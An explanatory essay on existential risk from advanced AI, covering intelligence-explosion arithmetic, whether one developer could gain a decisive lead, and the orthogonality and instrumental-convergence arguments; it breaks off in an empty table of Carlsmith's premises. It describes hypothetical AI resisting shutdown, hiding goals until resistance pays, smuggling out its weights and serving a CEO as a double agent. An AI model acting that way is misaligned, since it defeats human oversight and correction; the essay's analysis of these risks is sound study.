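# Existential risk from advanced AI and the concentration of decision-making among developers

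## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the possibility that future AI systems cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers and computer scientists have debated it for decades, and governments joined the debate at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Nobody can measure the risk directly, but in *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

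One influential line of thought ties existential risk from advanced AI to a very small number of actors. If a single superintelligent system, or a handful of them, could outmatch everyone else, humanity's future would depend on how those systems behave, and therefore on the people who build them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, called this the superintelligence perspective in a 2020 essay. He also described two other perspectives, in which danger comes from many systems and institutions at once. The choice of perspective affects whether people look for solutions in a few companies or in markets, militaries and governments across the world.

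### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). He called a risk "existential" if it was both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style world regime that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover, but a permanent one could. Ord later defined an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, from Convergence Analysis, reports that Ord did not mean that only humans count. On either definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe, for instance under human or artificial rulers they could never remove. Bostrom also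 argued that societies cannot rely on trial and error, their usual way of learning to manage hazards, because the first error may leave nobody able to learn from it.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define machine superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, beats every human at that task but is not superintelligent under this definition because it is not general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The higher bar is probably the relevant one for questions of power, since a system that tried to dominate the world would face governments and corporations, each with thousands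 of experts.

An agent is a system that pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps. A system that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent, even if its answer is very good. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of an agent, in which researchers quickly adapted GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to browse the web and to design and carry out chemistry experiments.

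Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, describes the alignment problem as how to build AI agents whose goals are the intentions of the human principal, the person or body they act for. Bostrom (2002) illustrates how alignment could fail with a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A robust system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. A self-driving car that handles dry roads well but swerves at its first snowfall lacks robustness, even if its goal is right. Problems of alignment and robustness overlap in training. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors point out that the reward signal usually captures the designers' objective only in part, so a system may learn to earn the reward without doing what the designers intended. Training data also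 never cover every situation, and a system may pursue undesirable goals in a new one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three ways AI can do harm. Misuse is unethical use by people, such as making a fake video of a politician to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the environment and incentives under which people act. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as intended and was not misused. Its interlocking timetables pushed states towards rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and on one prominent but contested reading this helped to cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the cases apart by asking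 whether better conduct by one person or group could have greatly reduced the chance of harm. It could have with misuse or an accident, but a structural risk would stay much the same.

Later papers divide the risks in similar ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment is when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is when the system did not know it would cause harm, as when an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a line it did not know needed repair. The paper's other two categories are misuse and structural risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The categories in all these schemes can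 overlap. For example, Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its own weights (the learned parameters that make up the model), which is both misalignment and misuse.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

People who take the superintelligence perspective argue that intelligence solves problems, produces wealth and underlies military power, so an agent with vastly more of it than anyone else could threaten human control and human existence. Dafoe traced the view to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thought the perspective most illuminating if progress came in a rapid burst, for instance through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

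Dafoe's second picture, the ecology perspective, is of a diverse global population of AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or corporations, with none far more capable than the rest. The third compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity. On this view, even quite ordinary AI could shift the balance of military power, make surveillance cheaper or widen inequality. Dafoe considered it the view closest to that of most economists and policy analysts. He did not ask readers to pick one picture. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence still has reason to study the economy and geopolitics in which it would emerge.

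Dafoe groups the superintelligence perspective with accident and misuse because of responsibility and timing. In both accident and misuse, a person or group could have averted the harm through better motives, more caution or greater competence, and the opportunity came just before somebody deployed or used the system. A scenario with one overwhelmingly powerful machine fits this pattern well because the machine has identifiable builders and a moment at which they switch it on. Dafoe concluded that the more weight people give to this scenario, especially to rapid self-improvement starting soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build superintelligence and to help them have the best culture, organisation, safety expertise and infrastructure. If risk lies mainly in the ecology or in the slow effects of a general-purpose technology, it may be just as large, but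 the opportunities to reduce it are spread across many institutions.

Dafoe argued that the superintelligence scenario is sufficient for existential risk from AI but not necessary. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe AI that helps states track one another's missiles and submarines, so that each side fears losing its ability to retaliate and has a reason to escalate first in a crisis. Dafoe suspected that people concerned with existential risk favour the superintelligence perspective because it offers the most novel, concrete and direct ways for humans to lose all power. That would explain the perspective's appeal, but a vivid route to disaster is not necessarily the most likely one. In his 2022 chapter, he changed the framework and treated AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an "intelligence technology", each roughly a special case of the one before.

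### Five claims

Dafoe did not number the steps, but the reasoning that leads from superintelligence to a handful of developers comes down to five claims.

1. AI agents may come to exceed humans by a wide margin in nearly all cognitive work, including research and strategy.
2. One such agent, or a few, may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition.
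3. Humanity's future would then depend on the goals of those agents and on how reliably they behave.
4. Disaster would come mainly by accident or by misuse.
5. The few people who build and direct such agents therefore make the choices that matter most.

The claim about ability has considerable support among AI researchers. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors see no fundamental reason for progress to halt at human level, because AI systems can act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run in millions of copies. Shah and colleagues plan on the same assumption. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that automated research will then speed up further research. These are expert judgements, some from people who build the systems. Bostrom and colleagues were more reserved, treating the arrival of superintelligence this century as an assumption and studying what would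 follow from it.

Superhuman ability would not necessarily give one developer a decisive lead. Several developers could reach that level within months of one another, and their systems might hold each other in check. Concluding that one would dominate requires a further premise, usually that progress at the front becomes so fast that a few months' head start turns into an enormous gap. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. But they put no limit on speed in calendar time, so progress that is gradual in their sense could still leave one developer far ahead. The leader would not strictly need a system more intelligent than any human, since Shah and colleagues observe that automating present human abilities and running them at far larger scale and speed could yield results beyond what humans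 accomplish.

If AI agents far exceed humans but nobody gains a decisive lead, the claim about goals becomes much weaker. Each system's goals would still matter to the people around it, but the fate of humanity would depend on how the many systems, firms and states interact. Existential risk would remain. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how autonomous systems could become faster and cheaper than human workers, so that companies, governments and militaries have to deploy them widely and cut back on human checks or lose to their competitors. Control over critical functions would pass to AI systems without any of them seeking it or any single one becoming dominant.

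A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Write S for the case in which one or a few agents gain a decisive lead, and X for an existential catastrophe from AI. Then

P(X) = P(S) × P(X given S) + P(not S) × P(X given not S).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks vastly superhuman agents have a 60% chance of arriving, and that a decisive lead has a 25% chance if they arrive and none if they don't. That person must set P(S) at 15%. If catastrophe is 40% likely in that scenario, the scenario adds 6 percentage points to the total risk. A 7% chance of catastrophe in the remaining 85% of cases adds about the same amount. So a person can think the superintelligence scenario is by far the most dangerous one and still find half of the total risk outside it.

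Accidents and misuse can happen without a dominant agent, as crashes and fake videos already show. The stronger claim that they account for most of the danger does depend on such an agent. If there is one, the claim is fairly plausible, since either the agent does something its operators did not want, or the operators wanted something terrible. Even then, the immediate cause may itself have a structural cause. Bostrom and colleagues describe developers who race to be first and therefore invest less in safety research, accept fewer delays for testing and avoid control methods that would slow their systems down. A resulting catastrophe would look like an accident, but one developer's restraint might not have prevented it.

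Work to prevent accidents can also increase the risk of misuse. An aligned system does what its principal intends, and the principal may intend harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches would in principle avoid this. They look to robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance to protect against misuse. If they are right, alignment resolves only part of what the claim about goals leaves open, because the outcome still depends on the goals of the people in command.

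Besides the decisive lead, the cost of training also supports the claim that few people make the choices that matter. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors write that the few most powerful systems are trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Cost alone could keep the number of builders small even if no system ever dominated the world, though their decisions would then shape the future alongside those of many others. The claim could also be false even if the other four were true. A government could take over the leading project, a thief could copy the model, or competition could leave the builders with no real choice.

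A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). Meta and xAI also compete in the United States. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter. These models trail the best closed ones. The group has no clear boundary. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025. These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage risk as its models become more capable. Twelve companies is a small number for a technology this important, but too many for one to settle the outcome alone unless it pulls decisively ahead of the others.

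## Whether one developer's lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, that would allow complete world domination. A singleton, a related idea he had introduced in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A decisive advantage gives its holder the means to create a singleton, though the holder might decline to do so. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of such a choice, in which a project publishes its models or hands them to political leaders.

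Most leads are far from decisive. A company has a commercial lead if customers prefer its products, and a state has a military lead if it would probably win a war against a particular rival. Neither kind of lead lets its holder override everyone else at once. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it neither dominated the world nor stopped the Soviet Union from building its own.

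In mid-2026, any lead one top AI company had over the others was only commercial, and small. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. People who expect such a small lead to become decisive usually think AI systems that do AI research would make it so.

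### AI research done by AI

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because the difficulty of making new discoveries could grow faster than the machines' abilities, or research could run short of something that AI does not supply, such as computing power.

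Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyse a fast version of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). AI improves through more hardware and better software, by which they mean everything else, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. More hardware depends on factories, but better software can run on chips a company already owns. They therefore hold hardware fixed and ask what would happen once AI systems could do every task in AI research.

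Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the hardware needed to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. If each copy matched a leading human researcher, its developer would have a larger research staff than any in history. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this computing time to fall soon afterwards. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and guess that the additional researchers could shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

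Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on how quickly discoveries become harder. Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. These intervals, including the first two months, add up to eight months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress. Physical limits would intervene before that, but nobody knows how far above human ability they lie.

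### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson describe the balance between a growing workforce and harder problems with one number, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A little algebra shows why 1 is the threshold. Let R be cumulative research effort and S the level of software, so that S is proportional to R^r. If hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to S, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Cumulative effort then grows at a proportional rate of

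(dR/dt) / R ∝ S / R ∝ R^(r − 1).

When r is above 1, software's growth rate rises as research accumulates. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls and progress fades out. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four would take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days with r at 3, or 41, 55, 74 and 100 days with r at 0.7. Even in the slower case, software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from hardware, spending and software together. Progress that eventually fades out could therefore still include a year of rapid change, starting from systems that already match human researchers.

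Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
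| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

They consider vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI. They raised their guess to between 1 and 4 because measures of efficiency don't capture entirely new capabilities or some improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had more computing power every year when the historical gains were made, whereas the supply stays fixed in their scenario. Since 1 is in the middle of that range, the question can't be settled from the history of software.

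The data are also poor. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, but their average quality may have changed as the field grew. The vision estimate concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude that claims on this subject rest on weak data and misspecified models. They find the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and propose targeted experiments to improve it.

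The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), disputing the idea that self-improving AI would sustain accelerating growth in intelligence until it far surpassed humans. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he argues that several facts count against it: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits eventually constrain growth, and huge increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in intelligence.

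There is good evidence that ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. But this alone does not put r below 1, because the research workforce also grows in the feedback loop and may grow faster than the effort required. Davidson has estimated that r for graphics chips was about 5 between 2006 and 2022, though that may be too high. Thorstad's argument is stronger against an explosion without a foreseeable end than against a short one. Ten doublings would multiply software efficiency about a thousandfold, which could leave rivals far behind even if progress then stopped.

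A shortage of computing power is probably the most serious technical obstacle. AI researchers learn largely by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Even a million automated researchers would make little progress without chips to test their ideas on. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also find bugs before a run starts and stop it once they have the useful results. Training a new model can take months, but developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

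These replies are less convincing if the best algorithms only help at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² however many discoveries the automated researchers make. The real relationship is surely less strict, but Cunningham and colleagues think there is good evidence that past algorithmic progress has favoured large scales.

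### Evidence from 2026

AI already helps people do AI research, though it does not yet do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this partial feedback loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration in AI progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. They multiplied the return to research, the gain in research effort from a more capable model, and the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product exceeds 1, the loop can sustain the acceleration.

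They set the return to research, their counterpart of r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the gain in capability they use 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Each additional index point would then have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for acceleration to be self-sustaining. To estimate the actual increase, they spread a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9% a point. They think the true figure is probably lower, because the staff overestimated the gain, but also that it has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

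This result depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all of training rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

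In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided more direct evidence. METR had access to internal information at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and saw no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop it. People still directed the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

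In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The measured speed-up is smaller than threefold, but it came within about a year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports are a poor measure of research output. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, and the result depends on models it has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating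 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once in spring 2026 with no lasting change of pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's separate study of public models, reports rapid gains that are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's own threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. The central estimate of the speedup is 1.9, with an interval that extends well below and above 2, so the data could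 support either position.

A doubling of research speed with people in charge does not show that progress would keep accelerating without them. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, and still considers one far from inevitable. More capable models have added more research labour than he expected. That labour has roughly doubled the pace of research without running into a shortage of computing power, and he takes this to refute the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow research later, which he always thought was the more plausible version of the bottleneck claim. Some of the recent speed-up may also have come from a fruitful new approach, reinforcement learning, rather than from additional effort.

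### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

Suppose capability doubles every D months, and a follower repeats the leader's progress L months later. At time t the leader's capability is proportional to 2^(t/D) and the follower's to 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(L/D).

The capability gap therefore depends on how many times capability doubles during the lead. A three-month lead makes a developer 1.19 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles yearly, and 8 times as capable if it doubles monthly.

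| Lead | Doubling in 12 months | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06× | 1.12× | 1.41× | 2× |
| 3 months | 1.19× | 1.41× | 2.83× | 8× |
| 6 months | 1.41× | 2× | 8× | 64× |

The ratio between leader and follower stays constant if the doubling time does, and grows only if progress accelerates. In the accelerating example above, where doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, and so on, a follower who starts two months late is behind by a factor of 2 when the leader completes the first doubling. When the leader completes the eighth, a little over seven months in, the factor is about 20. In the fading example, the same delay leaves the follower behind by a factor of 2 at the leader's first doubling and about 1.4 at the third. A lead of a few months is therefore much more dangerous if r is above 1.

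In Eth and Davidson's model, a doubling means that the same chips do twice as much cognitive work, so a company ahead by a factor of 8 resembles one with eight times as many researchers. That is a formidable advantage but not obviously a decisive one. A government or a richer rival could make up for it by using eight times as many chips, though this would not be realistic against a lead of several hundred times. New abilities could matter more than the ratio, since a large number of average chess players cannot reliably beat a grandmaster by working together.

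The formula also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed this, most prominently in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements made in many places, which firms copy, buy and build on. He therefore thought a single project was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the economy. The leading AI companies have been close to one another since 2024, which fits his view. In the formula, copying shortens L. If a follower could reproduce each advance within two weeks, the leader would be only about 1.4 times ahead, even with monthly doublings.

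But copying may become harder when it matters most. Today discoveries spread through publications, released products and researchers who change employers. A company whose research staff consisted mainly of AI systems would lose few people to competitors, and it could use its best models internally without selling them. Anthropic's dealings with METR are a small example. The company said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so in its own judgement some of what it knows has not spread.

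### How a company could gain power over states

Cotra's June 2026 argument starts from the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already use AI to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and too extensive for humans to follow, and militaries may eventually depend on it completely. If one company pulled far enough ahead, nobody else's systems would be good enough to guard against its own, and people would have to rely, in her example, on Anthropic's model Claude to protect them from Claude.

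She thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months could reach this position once AI matches human researchers. It could then gain power in two ways. It could sell its AI to the government until law enforcement and the armed forces depended on it. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the state would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or it could keep its best systems for itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the American military. A company could take either route even if its AI were perfectly aligned.

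Forethought suggests that a project that quickly reached superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed, manoeuvre them into doing what it wants, or sabotage their attempts to catch up. Forethought calls these scenarios speculative. Its argument depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough to produce very capable systems, and takes place mostly inside one project without outside help.

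One response would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra sees two difficulties with that. A tighter race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe, and nobody can easily arrange for competitors to stay level. She is more interested in two other remedies:

1. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model that they use internally.
2. Companies would have to train their models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

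The rule on access would stop a company from keeping a large private lead. Rivals could use the model for their own research, which would probably shorten the lead, though they would not learn how to build the model. The rule would considerably change current practice, since the models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased internal ones that finished training between July and October 2026. The rule would also put dangerous capabilities in more hands, and a company could weaken it through prices or limits on use unless it covered those too.

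The rule on obedience addresses the double agents more directly. It would protect people only as well as the law does, so it would help little against a government that had first rewritten the law. It also requires someone to detect a loyalty that the developer has hidden. Cotra says that both remedies would need a third party to verify compliance. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can gain deep access to a company but may have to leave most of their best evidence out of their public reports.

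### Factories, theft and governments

Weapons and armies are physical, so an AI system cannot create them by reasoning alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They expect fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. Weapons development involves both kinds of work. An AI system could design a drone in an afternoon, but someone would still have to get the materials, build a factory and test the product, all of which takes time and is hard to hide. MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid industrial growth would eventually follow. However, a leading developer that needed this growth would still be exposed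 for months or years before it arrived.

Some routes to power require little industrial capacity. Without building anything new, a company could attack computer networks, manipulate public opinion or exploit the dependence that Cotra describes. But that dependence requires governments and businesses to adopt the company's systems widely, and new technology usually spreads more slowly than its inventors expect.

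The leader's advantage might also be too narrow to be decisive. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration more likely, in the near term, in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI that excels at improving algorithms could still be mediocre at politics or war, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. It would still continue to improve AI, because that requires only the skills used in AI research. But progress could spill over into other fields, for example if the automated researchers discovered how to make a system learn from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could grow into large differences in power.

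Theft could end a lead suddenly. A thief who copied a model's weights would trail the leader only by the age of the copy. With monthly doublings, a month-old copy would leave the thief behind by a factor of 2, however large the lead had been before. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model at scale, and would have to keep up with the leader's later progress or steal again. A state with large data centres could do this more easily than a criminal group, so theft would be more likely to create a second great power in AI than to spread power broadly. A company that protected its weights well might prevent the theft.

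Governments are the most obvious check on a private company. Forethought considers a company less likely to become a de facto world government than a project run by one or more states, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over by force. Whether this check works depends partly on how fast the change happens. Over a year, officials would have many opportunities to notice and respond. If most of the change came within a few weeks and inside the company, they might learn of it too late. They might also have come to rely on the company's systems for advice and defence. Even if the government did take over the company, the lead would remain and pass to the state.

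Forethought suggests that other countries could then demand access to the model by threatening war or withholding components needed to make advanced chips. Countries that feared permanent subordination might also steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the leading project. If progress depended on a growing supply of chips, that dependence would slow an intelligence explosion and make the threat to withhold components more effective. A multinational coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would face fewer such threats. The leader would be much harder to restrain if software alone could sustain the acceleration. A private company would probably need its government's support or inattention to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

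## Why the goals of a superintelligent agent would matter most

A developer with a decisive lead could shape the future only if its systems did what it wanted. Systems with other goals could take control from the developer as well as from everyone else. People who fear this usually argue from four premises:

1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
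3. Training selects for behaviour, so developers cannot choose a system's goals directly.
4. Nobody can correct an agent that already has decisive power.

### From intelligence to power-seeking

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the ends are. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

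Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent might not realise that filling the world with paperclips is wrong. Even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, he says, an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to grasp them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the simpler example of an AI programmed to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

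The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* makes the more practical claim that people who could build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, including good ones. Bostrom says that if designers can successfully engineer an agent's goals, people can predict that the agent will pursue them. The thesis implies only that high intelligence would not automatically bring good goals.

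Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same means. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system that calculates digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers. It can't calculate any once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown whether or not it fears death. Even a modest goal may lack a natural stopping point. An agent whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, if this had no downside and nothing else would serve its goal better.

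A superintelligent agent has the clearest reasons to acquire resources without limit when it has no significant rivals. An agent with equally powerful competitors might gain too little from expanding to justify it, and Bostrom wrote that strategic considerations complicate such an agent's reasons in ways people do not yet understand. A decisive lead therefore makes instrumental convergence more plausible and more dangerous.

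Both theses are worrying largely because developers cannot simply write the right goals into a system. They build language models by adjusting billions of parameters until the model scores well on some measure of behaviour. Carlsmith describes this as a search for systems that perform well, whose objectives the developers neither directly control nor understand. Developers cannot use the scores to distinguish two systems that behave alike in training for different reasons, just as a shop owner cannot tell from the accounts whether a cashier is honest only because of the cameras.

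Engineers usually cope with such uncertainty by fixing faults as they appear. Carlsmith thinks this might work with AI too, since accidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But an agent that wanted power, unlike radioactive contamination, would try to stop people from correcting the problem. It might also behave well for years, until open resistance was worth the risk. Correction works only while people can enforce it, and an agent with a decisive advantage could, by definition, defeat them.

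### Two ways training can go wrong

Developers may reward a system for something other than what they want, which researchers call reward misspecification. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They based the reward on the height of one face of the red brick, and the system learned to turn the brick instead of stacking it. Stuart Russell has imagined the same mistake on a larger scale, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

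A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it happens when the learned goal fits the training data but leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were abundant, learned to chop them down as fast as it could, and then destroyed the forest in places where trees were scarcer.

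A better reward would have fixed the brick-stacker, and the key collector needed more varied training. Neither remedy would be easy to apply to a superintelligence, because developers cannot let a system take over the world to find out how it behaves afterwards. However varied its training, an agent would face a new situation when it first became strong enough to ignore people.

### Carlsmith's estimate

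Carlsmith turned these concerns into six premises about the period up to 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming that the premises above it in the table are true.

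| Premise | Probability | Running product | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
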